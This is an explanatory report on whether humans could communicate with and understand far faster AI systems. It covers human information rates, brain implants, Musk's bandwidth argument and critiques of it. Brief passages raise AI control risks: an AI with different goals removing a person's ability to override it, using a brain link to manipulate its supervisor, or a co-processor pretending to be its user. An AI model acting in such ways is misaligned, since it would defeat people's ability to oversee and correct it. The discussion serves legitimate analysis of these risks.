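# Whether humans could connect with and understand a much faster, more capable artificial system

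## What it would mean to connect with and understand a faster system

Neuroscientists, engineers and philosophers have asked whether people could connect with and understand an artificial system much faster and more capable than themselves. Interest in the question comes partly from brain implants, which already let some paralysed people control computers, and partly from the prospect of superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

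Connecting with a faster system means exchanging information with it at a useful pace, while understanding it means knowing what it does and why. These are separate problems, because a person can do either without the other. A student could receive every page of an advanced proof in one second and follow none of it, while two mathematicians can reach a full understanding over a bad telephone line.

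### What "faster" can mean

A system can be faster because each step of its thinking takes less time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At the top of that range, a person who takes one minute to answer a question delays the system by the equivalent of 100 minutes at human speed. Amodei adds that the physical world or other software may also delay it. For example, the system would still have to wait for a bacterial culture to grow.

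A system can also be faster because many copies of it work at once. Amodei expects that the computers used to train such a model could run millions of copies, working separately or together. Copies shorten a job only to the extent that the job can be split into independent parts. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy needs to read one, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before. Even if each copy worked slowly enough for a human overseer to follow, nobody could follow a million of them.

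Copies of an artificial system can also pass on what they have learned quickly, a point central to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of brains and machines in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Identical copies can each study different data, work out how their own weights should change, and then average the changes, so that every copy benefits from what all of them saw. In an interview that appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits this way.

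Averaging works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. But each brain has its own neural format, the way it represents thoughts, beliefs and skills in its activity and connections. Two people therefore have no matching connections to average. Hinton argues that knowledge tied to one piece of hardware can be passed on only when a learner imitates a teacher's outputs, which is slow.

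All of this concerns speed, which is different from capability. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but can do little else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, summarises a "speed superintelligence" as one that does what a human does, only faster, and a "quality superintelligence" as one that carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all.

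Extra time closes only one of these gaps. If a system only thinks fast, a person can study the record of its work afterwards, as a chess player reviews a blitz game the next morning. But if the system does something the person could not do in any amount of time, slowing the record down may not help. Speed and ability are hard to separate in practice, because someone with a hundred days for a problem will often look cleverer than the same person with one day. Amodei's imagined system has both advantages, since he also supposes it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

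### Bits, and the information rate of a typist

We can compare how fast a hand, a voice and an implant convey information by measuring each in bits per second. A bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can single out one item among 2^20, or about a million, so naming the item takes 20 bits. A signal's information rate is the amount of uncertainty it removes per second.

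Where the possible outcomes are not equally likely, the average information in one outcome is its entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability of outcome i. The more surprising an outcome is, the more it tells the receiver, so an outcome that everyone expected adds little to the sum. When all n outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, apply this to an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

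2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Letters in English are far from equally likely, and the preceding text usually narrows down what comes next. After "th", for example, a reader would expect "e" and be very surprised by "x". Each keystroke therefore carries less information than it would if all 26 letters were equally likely. In that case, it would carry log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, and a typist making 10 keystrokes per second would produce 47 bits per second.

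The mathematician Claude Shannon measured how strong this effect is in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and told them the right letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 characters, counting spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly, or 69 per cent. In another run, the person kept guessing until each character was correct, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 characters. From experiments of this kind, including some in which the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter. The rest is redundancy that a reader could have filled in. Typists seem to rely on this redundancy too, as Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down drastically when copying random characters.

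The calculation also depends on having a task. A camera could record each finger's position to the micron and each keystroke to the millisecond, and the number of bits would grow with the precision of the camera. Zheng and Meister avoid this by counting only differences that matter to the result. Striking the wrong key changes the text, while striking the right key a millisecond late does not. Formally, they take the information rate to be

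I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions in one second and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the whole context C, including the manuscript. For a perfect copy the second term is zero, because the manuscript fixes every keystroke. Random errors make it larger and bring the rate down.

This report uses "human throughput" for the information rate of what a person deliberately takes in or does in a task. Zheng and Meister find rates of the same order of magnitude in many other activities, though they describe such numbers as rough, and in some cases accurate only to within a factor of two.

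Important information can still get through at a low rate. An investor who answers "sell" to a broker's yes-or-no question sends at most one bit, but that answer may move a large sum of money. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) makes the general point that a short sentence can convey a great deal because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, and the words only have to update that shared context.

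At the typist's rate of 10 bits per second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to send Hinton's trillion bits. That comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because the trillion includes any redundancy in the numbers that the copies exchange, much as 47 bits per second includes the redundancy in the typist's keystrokes. But even if 99.9 per cent of the exchange were redundant, the person would still need about three years to send the rest.

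### What a brain-computer interface does

People type with their muscles and read with their eyes. A brain-computer interface (BCI) bypasses muscles and senses by reading neural activity into a computer or stimulating neurons from one. *Brain-computer interfaces* (Wolpaw, Millán and Ramsey, 2020) contrasts this with the body's own arrangement, in which the nervous system acts on the world by activating muscles and releasing hormones. The international standard for terms in the field, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* (2025), covers devices that only read and devices that both read and write.

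Reading brain activity starts with sensors, either outside the skull or surgically implanted. Each channel, often a single electrode, measures voltage over time in one region of the brain. A program called a decoder then turns these measurements into text, speech or movement. Developers usually train it by machine learning on recordings for which they know what the person was trying to do. In one common design for paralysed patients, surgeons place about 100 electrodes in a part of the brain that plans or controls movement, and the device records the electrical pulses of nearby neurons. The decoder infers the intended movement, and a robot arm carries it out. This decoder detects an attempt to move, which is very different from a finished argument or a memory.

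To write to the brain, a computer sends signals to electrodes, which make neurons fire. Some implants for blindness, for example, stimulate cells at the back of the eye in a pattern based on the picture from a video camera. The person's brain still has to interpret this activity.

Engineers often describe a BCI by its device bandwidth, which is how much neural activity it can record or stimulate, regardless of what use the person can make of it. Device bandwidth can be far higher than human throughput. A hypothetical implant that measures 1,000 channels 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits per measurement, would record 200 million bits per second. If the user composed text through it at the typist's pace, their throughput would be 10 bits per second.

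The other 199,999,990 can still be useful. Jiang points out that a slow signal can be buried in noisy activity across much of the brain, so a decoder may need a very rich recording to recover a few bits reliably. More electrodes can therefore raise the throughput of someone whose decoder still makes mistakes. The gain should shrink once the decoder gets nearly everything right, because throughput is then limited by how long the person takes to decide what to say next.

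Jiang places the brain states that a decoder can tell apart at a level between the device and the person. Some of these states are not messages. The brain's language system may activate a candidate word that the speaker then rejects, or the brain may prepare a movement that never happens. A device that transmitted everything it could decode would send more bits, but the user would not have said most of what it sent. So on Jiang's account, the rate at which people select and confirm what they mean becomes the limit as devices improve. Jiang bases this on an argument about how behaviour is organised, not on a measurement, and accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings than behaviour reveals.

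### Checking, predicting and explaining

"Understanding" is at least as ambiguous as "faster", so it helps to split it into three grades: checking whether an output is right, predicting what the system will do, and explaining why it does it.

A specialist diagnoses an overactive thyroid gland in a patient with a racing heart and unexplained weight loss, and prescribes tablets. Some weeks later, the patient's pulse has settled and a blood test shows normal hormone levels. The patient can now check that the treatment worked without knowing how. After a few years of appointments, the patient may also be able to predict that the specialist will raise the dose if the next test shows the hormone creeping up. To explain that decision, the patient has to know that the gland makes too much hormone and that the drug blocks its production. That knowledge also explains things that checking and predicting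 don't, such as why relief took weeks (the drug doesn't affect hormone that the gland has already made and stored), and it lets the patient work out what would probably happen if they stopped the tablets early.

People do not always gain these abilities in order. The patient might foresee that the specialist will raise the dose but be unable to tell whether that is correct. Conversely, most people can verify that a key opens a lock without being able to predict which key the locksmith will pick. A claim that humans will or won't "understand" an advanced system may be true of one grade of understanding and false of another, so it is worth asking which grade the speaker means.

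Astronomy shows the gap between predicting and explaining on a larger scale. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Johannes Kepler condensed Tycho Brahe's extensive records of planetary positions into three laws. These laws let Kepler predict where Venus would be, but not explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained why, and also covered moons and comets.

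Queloz and Beckmann measure the achievement in bits. Let L(M) be the length of a model, such as a set of laws, and L(D|M) the length of what one must add to the model to recover the data D. Kepler's laws are short and leave little to add, so the sum L(M) + L(D|M) is far shorter than Brahe's records. They argue that human understanding tends towards short models partly because memory is limited and partly because people have to show and teach one another what they know. A system trained only to predict accurately is under no such pressure, so it can end up with what they call opaque understanding, in which excellent predictions come from a model too complicated for anyone to state.

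Understanding a system depends partly on how quickly a person can take in an explanation of it. At the typist's 10 bits per second, an hour of explanation carries 36,000 bits, or roughly 7,200 words. In that time, a teacher can explain Newton's laws to a student who already knows some mathematics. If the shortest adequate account of what a system does runs to billions of bits, a person would need years to hear it, even with a perfect connection and a fully cooperative system. This calculation doesn't show whether accounts of advanced systems have to be that long.

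### The main views and where they part

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, says that people "have a bandwidth problem" and that a wider channel to the brain would let them keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister argue that the limit is the pace of human thought, and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second with or without the implant. Others argue that machines would outgrow even people whose mental abilities had been raised above the normal human range by implants, genes, drugs or other means. Some think humans could not understand a more capable system, because a lesser mind cannot understand a greater one, any more than a dog can follow algebra. Others think human reasoning is general enough to reach any explanation, given time and aids such as writing.

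Musk and his critics disagree first about a question of neuroscience, whether people think much faster than they can speak or type. If they do, a device would still have to translate between the machine's representations and one particular person's neural format, and it is unclear how much engineers would need to know about the brain to build such a device. Someone who thinks that machines will outgrow augmented humans can accept Musk's view on both points and still object that in a hybrid system (a person and an artificial system joined closely enough to act as one), the artificial part could keep improving long after the biological part had stopped. Whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one depends on whether the more capable system does more of the kind of reasoning that people already do, or something that they have no capacity for. It also depends on what level of understanding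 is meant, because people who will never be able to explain a result may still be able to check it.

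## The view that a wider channel to the brain would let people keep up

The best-known case for brain implants as an answer to AI comes from Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016. He has made it piecemeal, over ten years of interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People think more than they can express, because they have to squeeze their thoughts into a few words or keystrokes.
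2. Computers exchange data vastly faster than anyone can speak or type.
3. To an AI that has to wait for a person's answer, the person is therefore about as responsive as a tree is to a human.
4. An implant could raise the rate at which people communicate by orders of magnitude.
5. The faster people can communicate, the better an AI can learn what they want and act on it.

Musk concludes that a faster channel would keep human will coupled to the machine.

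### How Musk's argument developed

Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes a 2016 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator in which Musk said that "we're currently bandwidth limited". He linked the problem to AI safety, saying that efforts to spread AI widely should be combined with a fast interface to the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

By 2024 Musk had added numbers to his argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. He counts each token as one bit, but by Shannon's estimate a five-letter word carries about five. The conclusion still holds for anyone who speaks and writes fewer than about 17,000 words a day. But the average includes the hours a person spends asleep,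 so it is a poor measure of how fast someone can respond to an AI.

Musk used a peak rate instead when he spoke to Chinese state television on 23 September 2026. According to a summary in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put the human maximum at about 100 bits per second and communication between computers at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. His figure for people is ten times the rate of Zheng and Meister's typist, but computers would still communicate about ten billion times faster.

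In the podcast, Musk also gives his fullest account of why people can't express all they think. A speaker has to guess what the listener already knows, compress an idea into a few syllables, and hope that the listener expands them into something close to the original, and much is lost in the process. Musk accepts that this compression may be useful, since it forces people to pick out what matters most. He expects people with faster channels to become more verbose, which would mean that some of the extra bits an implant sends are padding. He compares this to software. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory and he thought about every byte, whereas an iPhone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes.

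In 2024 he suggested that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports that he now admits current devices are far from the interface he has in mind. But on 30 October 2026 he predicted that output through Neuralink's first product would "vastly exceed" the fastest speech or typing in a few years. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), which reports the prediction, notes that the prototype still lacks scientific or regulatory certification. The company puts the prototype's speed at 75 words per minute, or about 6 bits per second by the typist's formula, so a megabit per second would be 160,000 times faster.

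I think the image of the tree makes the problem look more uniform than it is, because how much a person slows the system down depends on how often it has to wait for them.

A faster channel to the brain is most useful to people who want to steer an AI in fine detail. No one could type fast enough to give an AI human judgement on thousands of small steps an hour. If the AI needs only one yes-or-no decision a day, the answer takes a single bit, and an implant would save the person a second or two.

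### The embodiment factor

The idea that people think more than they can express also has a numerical version. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an intelligence's embodiment factor as

embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate

An intelligence with a very high factor is "locked in", because it can work out far more than it can share. Lawrence gives rough values for a desktop computer and a person:

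| | Desktop computer | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power (operations per second) | about 10^10 | perhaps 10^18 |
| Communication rate (bits per second) | about 10^9 | about 10^2 |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about 10^16 |

The human communication rate comes from a published estimate of 60 bits per second for talking or reading, which Lawrence rounds up to 100. It excludes visual communication. The figure for the brain's computing power is much less certain, because it estimates what a full simulation of a brain would require, and nobody understands the brain well enough to run one. But even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the human factor would be 10^13, still a trillion times the computer's, and Lawrence's point that people can share only a minute fraction of what their brains compute would still hold.

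The ratio can't show whether the computation people don't communicate is worth sharing. A lot of the brain's computation goes to keeping the body upright or processing what the eyes see. Even in deliberate thought, one short message may take a lot of computation. Someone who multiplies two long numbers in their head goes through many steps, and the listener usually wants only the answer. So a high embodiment factor could mean that a person has many finished thoughts they can't communicate fast enough, as Musk's argument requires, or that each thought takes an enormous amount of computation to produce. Zheng and Meister's claim that thought itself runs at about 10 bits per second would fit Lawrence's numbers as well as Musk's argument does.

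Lawrence himself does not call for implants. He compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, and argues that people have become good at modelling one another because they can say so little. In his example, a man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa and puts the kettle on for her favourite hot drink. When she hears it boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises he has understood that her seriously ill mother has died. The sound carries very little information, but each already knows most of what it means. Lawrence also thinks that keeping some motives private protects people's freedom. He would rather have machines explain their decisions in terms people understand, so that the machine has to adapt to people.

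### What a faster channel would do for control

Even if the implant works, Musk still needs a reason for a far more capable system to attend to what people send it. In the 2024 podcast, he suggests that humans could be a "source of will". He divides the mind into a limbic system, which supplies basic drives, and a cortex, which thinks and plans. He says the cortex is much smarter but spends most of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and an AI could extend it.

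The comparison with the cortex and limbic system shows that a smarter part can serve a simpler one, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI would serve its user. A person's cortex and limbic system developed together in one body and neither can outlive it, whereas an AI and its user can each survive without the other. niplav calls the comparison "leaky" in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a collection of arguments on both sides.

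Musk's argument assumes an AI that already wants to help. He introduced the tree comparison in 2024 as a problem even in "the most benign scenario", and in September 2026 he again described a friendly AI that was willing to serve. Such a system might well do better with more information about what people want, but that information would not make an unwilling system help them.

His other recent statements make this limit more important. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expects humans to lose control within ten years. In an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026, he said it was hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence combined. 快科技's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類* reports that he compared people in that position to chimpanzees trying to command humans. A chimpanzee that could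 state its wishes perfectly would still depend on humans choosing to grant them. Musk's views are consistent only if "keeping up" means that the AI knows what people want, not that people are in charge.

A closer connection might do more than pass on a person's wishes. niplav complains that nobody has explained clearly what "merging" with an AI would involve, and considers several possibilities. A person could rate the outcomes an AI proposes, with the ratings going straight from the brain into the system's objective. Human thinking could replace a part of the AI that seems especially likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning. Or the person could override the AI's actions, though an AI with different goals would then have a reason to remove the person's ability to interfere.

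niplav's main objection is that most of these proposals only speed up things a person could do at a keyboard. If no way of supervising an AI makes it safe at typing speed, doing the same thing faster probably won't make it much safer. A supporter can reply that some supervision works only at speed, and niplav grants that someone with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and catch a bad plan early. But a device that can write to the brain also gives an untrustworthy AI a direct way to manipulate its supervisor. A read-only device removes that danger, at the price of leaving the person to take in the AI's side of the exchange through eyes and ears. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* doubts that a trustworthy AI would need the implant at all, since it would understand speech very well and human thinking speed would be the tighter limit.

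### Merge Labs and a link without electrodes

Silicon Valley calls the hoped-for joining of people and AI "the Merge", which Vance, in *The Merge*, describes as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Merge Labs, a company backed by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is working towards such a connection and plans to make it without putting electrodes into brain tissue.

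An electrode picks up signals from neurons close to its tip, so recording from many more neurons generally means inserting many more electrodes. A Neuralink implant has about a thousand. Merge Labs seems to need hundreds of millions of connections, or even billions, to meet its aims, and nobody could thread that many wires through a living brain. The company proposes connecting with neurons through molecules and carrying the signals by ultrasound. In principle, a molecule in or near a neuron could change when the neuron fires, and ultrasound could detect the change from a distance, so one ultrasound device could cover a large volume of tissue.

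Both halves of the plan face physical obstacles. Molecules that drift freely spread slowly and in all directions, which makes it hard to tell which neuron fired and when. Ultrasound bends and scatters at boundaries between materials, and a signal from the brain has to cross several of these, including those at the skull, to reach a device outside the head. If Merge Labs overcomes these problems, it will have greatly increased the device's bandwidth, but people would send information faster only if they have more to send than their hands and voices can manage.

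### Moving to silicon by degrees

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy goes further than Musk and thinks a person could gradually become mostly artificial. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he begins by observing that he thinks much faster than he can talk. If a person had a silicon co-processor but could communicate with it only at the speed of language, the slow link would hold both back. It would also make the co-processor hard to correct if it began to pursue its own goals.

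McConaghy proposes starting with a weak co-processor and making it stronger only as its link to the brain gets faster. The brain would correct it constantly. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs, but here a single brain would supply the judgements in real time.

The co-processor might start with a tenth of the brain's computing power, grow to match the brain, and eventually have a thousand times as much. McConaghy imagines someone who has reached this stage by the age of 90 and whose body is about to die. Almost all of the person's computation happens in silicon, so they discard the biological part, which McConaghy thinks would matter no more than cutting a fingernail. He sums up the result as "it's all still you" in his slide presentation *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

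He supports this by pointing to how people adapt to tools. A practised cyclist feels that the bicycle is part of the body, and a typist feels the same about a keyboard. An artificial co-processor that developed alongside a brain, in constant contact with it, might come to feel like part of the person too.

But a cyclist who feels at one with a bicycle does not live on in the bicycle after dying. The feeling of unity is in the brain, which McConaghy's 90-year-old discards. Having silicon do most of the computing does not solve this problem. A programmer may use a data centre with far more computing power than their own brain, but nobody thinks the programmer would survive as the data centre.

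McConaghy acknowledges that a separate intelligence might emerge in the co-processor and feel more like the person's child. When the interviewer, Jim Rutt, suggests that a hostile AI could use the link to take over someone's brain, McConaghy replies that if the co-processor is you, the idea of it hacking you makes no sense. That reply assumes that the co-processor is the person, which is the point in dispute, and he then concedes that it might only be pretending to be. Asking it would not resolve the question, because he expects it to insist that it is the person whether or not that is true.

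A defender can point out that people survive gradual change. A woman of 90 has different beliefs, tastes and memories from the girl she was at 10, and much of the material in her body is new, yet we call her the same person. But the new material in her body takes over the work of the old, whereas McConaghy's co-processor is an addition, and his account doesn't guarantee that it would ever take over what the brain was doing. If a person's childhood memories stay in her neurons, they will be lost when those neurons die, however powerful the co-processor has become. The argument would be much stronger if the co-processor gradually took on her memories and character as well as her calculations.

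Even then, someone could cut the link while the brain was still healthy. The biological and artificial parts would then each have a claim to be the original person. They could not both be her, since they could go on to live separate lives. So a gradual transition isn't enough by itself to make the silicon part the same person. One response is that strict identity matters less than whether her memories, attachments and aims carry on in some form. McConaghy has a more modest hope of this sort, that at least some of the intelligences of the distant future will have human origins. Humanity could have such descendants without the people now alive being able to keep up.

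### What would have to be true

Musk's version of the view needs the first five of these claims, and McConaghy's needs all six:

- People have much more to communicate than they can say or type, in a form that would be useful to someone else.
- A device can read it from a particular brain and translate it for a machine, and engineers can get such devices to large numbers of people before AI has moved too far ahead. McConaghy, speaking in 2024, gave them three to ten years.
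- People can take in and judge what comes back at a similar speed. Musk accepts a version of this for conversation between people, saying that the listener would need an implant too.
- The AI is already disposed to act on what people want, and does worse than it could because it knows too little about what that is.
- The gain is large enough to matter, and goes on mattering as machines get faster.
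- Whatever remains after a person has moved from brain to silicon is still that person, or preserves enough of them to count as their keeping up.

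## The view that the limit is the pace of human thought

Zheng and Meister dispute Musk's assumption that people have far more to communicate than their hands and voices can convey. They argue that people perceive, decide and act at about the same slow rate, so an implant that bypassed the hands and voice would not remove the bottleneck. Their survey in a 2025 issue of *Neuron* draws on measurements from most of the past century and puts that rate at about 10 bits per second.

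### How the survey reaches ten bits per second

For each activity, Zheng and Meister count the outcomes that matter to the task, convert the count to bits and divide by the time taken. A typist's fingers might limit their speed rather than their thinking, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which people take information in first and act on it later.

Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve the cube from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver has to take in about 65 bits before the blindfold goes on. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, inspection took about 5.5 seconds:

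65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits per second

Solvers tend to spend about as much time looking as turning. If slow hands were the main obstacle, turning should take much longer than looking.

Solvers might be able to look faster but struggle to hold the pattern in short-term memory. Zheng and Meister test this with memory contests, where people have to retain information for longer. In "5 Minute Binary", contestants study ones and zeros for five minutes, then write down what they remember. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. In "Speed Cards", they memorise the order of a shuffled pack, which has about 2^226 possibilities. The 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second, although recall starts only five minutes after the pack first appears. Holding information for minutes instead of seconds doesn't seem to change the rate by much.

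The full set of rates runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 | reaction times with two to ten lamps |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 | placements by top-ranked players |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words per minute |
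| Playing StarCraft | 10 | key presses and clicks of a professional |
| Moving the forearm between targets | 10–12 | short bursts by practised subjects |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words per minute |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7–9 letters per glance |
| Recognising drawn objects | 30–50 | half-second displays |
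| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | speech recordings |

The highest rate is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude. The rates for the cube, the cards and the binary digits are much more reliable than some of the others, because the arrangements are random and the possibilities can be counted exactly. The rates for typing, listening, reading and StarCraft all use Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, and would double if the right number were two. The listening rate is also based on a guideline's recommended narration speed for comfortable listening, which is presumably slower than the fastest speed a listener could follow.

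The arithmetic behind a few of the entries is loose. A T-shaped Tetris piece has up to 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits, and Zheng and Meister say the best players place three or four pieces per second. That would give 16 to 21 bits per second, but they report 7. Their reading figure implies a speed of 340 to 540 words per minute, but they also write that speed readers triple their rate to reach 700, which implies an ordinary speed nearer 230 words per minute, or 19 bits per second. In the object experiment, most viewers named two of the 16 drawings shown for half a second. Picking two nouns from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes 20 bits, which gives 40 bits per second when divided by the display time. But the viewers could keep thinking after the picture vanished, so this probably overstates their rate.

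Some of these corrections raise the rates and others lower them, but none changes a rate by more than about threefold. The megabit per second that Musk hopes for is 20,000 times the highest rate in the table.

### A hundred million to one

The senses are far faster than this. A cone, one of the light-sensitive cells that people use for daytime vision, signals with a voltage that ranges over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and the voltage can change about 20 times per second. Zheng and Meister put these values into the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

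20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

One eye has about 6 million cones, which together could carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Dividing a round billion by the 10 bits per second of behaviour gives a "sifting number" of 10^8, meaning the eye could deliver about 100 million bits for every bit a person uses.

The ratio depends on where one measures. The retina compresses signals at least tenfold before they leave the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and at 50 pulses per second and 2 bits per pulse it carries at most 100 million bits per second, which makes the ratio there 10 million. Both ratios compare the eye's maximum capacity with what a person actually uses, and someone looking at a blank wall receives much less than a gigabit per second. Even a thousandfold correction, however, would still leave a ratio of 10,000 at the optic nerve.

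Zheng and Meister describe the gap by distinguishing an "outer" brain from an "inner" one. The outer brain handles the senses and muscles, and processes millions of signals at once. The inner brain combines a few relevant bits with goals and memories to decide what to do, seemingly for one thing at a time. At a party, people follow one conversation and lose the others. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait. Chess grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another, although a player who could evaluate them all at once would have a huge advantage.

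No one knows why the inner brain is so slow. A shortage of neurons probably isn't the reason, because a realistic model of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 of them and the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and control, has about a billion. Neurons aren't especially unreliable either, since a single one in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. One suggestion is that thinking evolved from steering, and an animal can steer in only one direction at a time. Another, which Scientific American also reports, is that the extra neurons let people switch rapidly between tasks. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives the example of a driver who glances between the mirrors and the speedometer and needs a few bits of different information from each.

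Nobody has explained what causes the limit, and this weakens any forecast about implants. The survey shows that people don't go much faster with the brains and bodies they have. A machine that took over some of the switching might raise the limit if switching is the cause, but extra wiring would not help if the limit comes from the way the cortex represents a goal. Until someone finds the mechanism, Zheng and Meister have good evidence that there is a limit, but much weaker evidence that it is permanent.

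### What this would mean for Neuralink

Zheng and Meister call the belief that we think far more than we can express "the Musk illusion", and explain it by analogy with vision. Only the centre of the visual field is sharp, but people feel that they see a whole room in sharp detail because they can look at any part of it on demand. Dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the table usually find that they took in very little. Likewise, a person thinking at 10 bits per second could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and because each is available, they all seem to be present at once.

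Zheng and Meister advise Musk to use a telephone, whose data rate engineers matched to human speech. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* uses the same figure for the pace of human thought to argue that telepathy with machines would be a "rather useless product". That is too strong if it includes people who can't speak, who would benefit enormously from communicating even at the rate of ordinary conversation. Zheng and Meister accept this, but point out that most paralysed people can talk, and could direct a robotic limb with a few spoken words if the robot inferred the rest.

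They expect artificial systems to work at thousands of bits per second, and they think people will then do best to stay out of the activities those systems take over, just as snails should stay off motorways.

### Why speech has two speeds

The survey gives two rates for speech, 13 and 39 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate the lower rate by applying the typist's formula to 160 words per minute. They take the higher rate from a study that used recordings in 17 languages and multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second. The results were similar across languages because those with less informative syllables tend to be spoken at more syllables per second.

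The 39 bits per second include much that a listener could have guessed. Someone who hears "once upon a" hardly needs the next word, but its syllable still adds to the total. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) therefore treats 39 bits per second as the rate for the sounds of speech, and cites another estimate of about 13 bits per second for its words. Neither number includes what tone of voice conveys, such as whether the speaker is joking.

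This makes little difference to the prospects of a megabit implant, but it matters for slower ones. Someone who types at 10 bits per second but could express themselves at 39 would communicate almost four times as fast with such an implant. They could get some of that gain without an implant, by dictating.

### Movement that nobody thinks about

People control their bodies much faster than they make deliberate choices. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the survey leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

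Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics, has put a number on this. On the company's website, Paradromics considers 14 major joints, gives each of them ten possible positions and samples them ten times per second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation treats every joint and every tenth of a second as independent, which is the same mistake as crediting a typist with 4.7 bits per letter. A bent knee will still be roughly as bent a tenth of a second later, and while a person walks, the position of the left leg helps predict that of the right. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, argue that the brain can encode the predictable part of its input using almost none of its capacity, so a fair measure should count only the unpredictable part. By that standard, walking on a level pavement would score far below 465, and catching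 oneself after a stumble would briefly score much higher. But a real body has over 200 ways of moving, and many joints can hold angles much finer than ten steps, so a fuller count could be higher. Sauerbrei is probably right about the direction, whatever the exact number is.

The body's automatic corrections don't necessarily give people a faster way to talk to a machine. A walker doesn't choose each correction at the ankle, and sending all of them to an AI would tell it how the person was walking but very little about what they wanted. Sauerbrei himself called the case for a limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle suggests trying to write a different sentence with each hand while speaking a third. The hands and mouth can each do their part, but the person can't think of three sentences at once. Angle takes this as evidence against the idea that the body holds the mind back.

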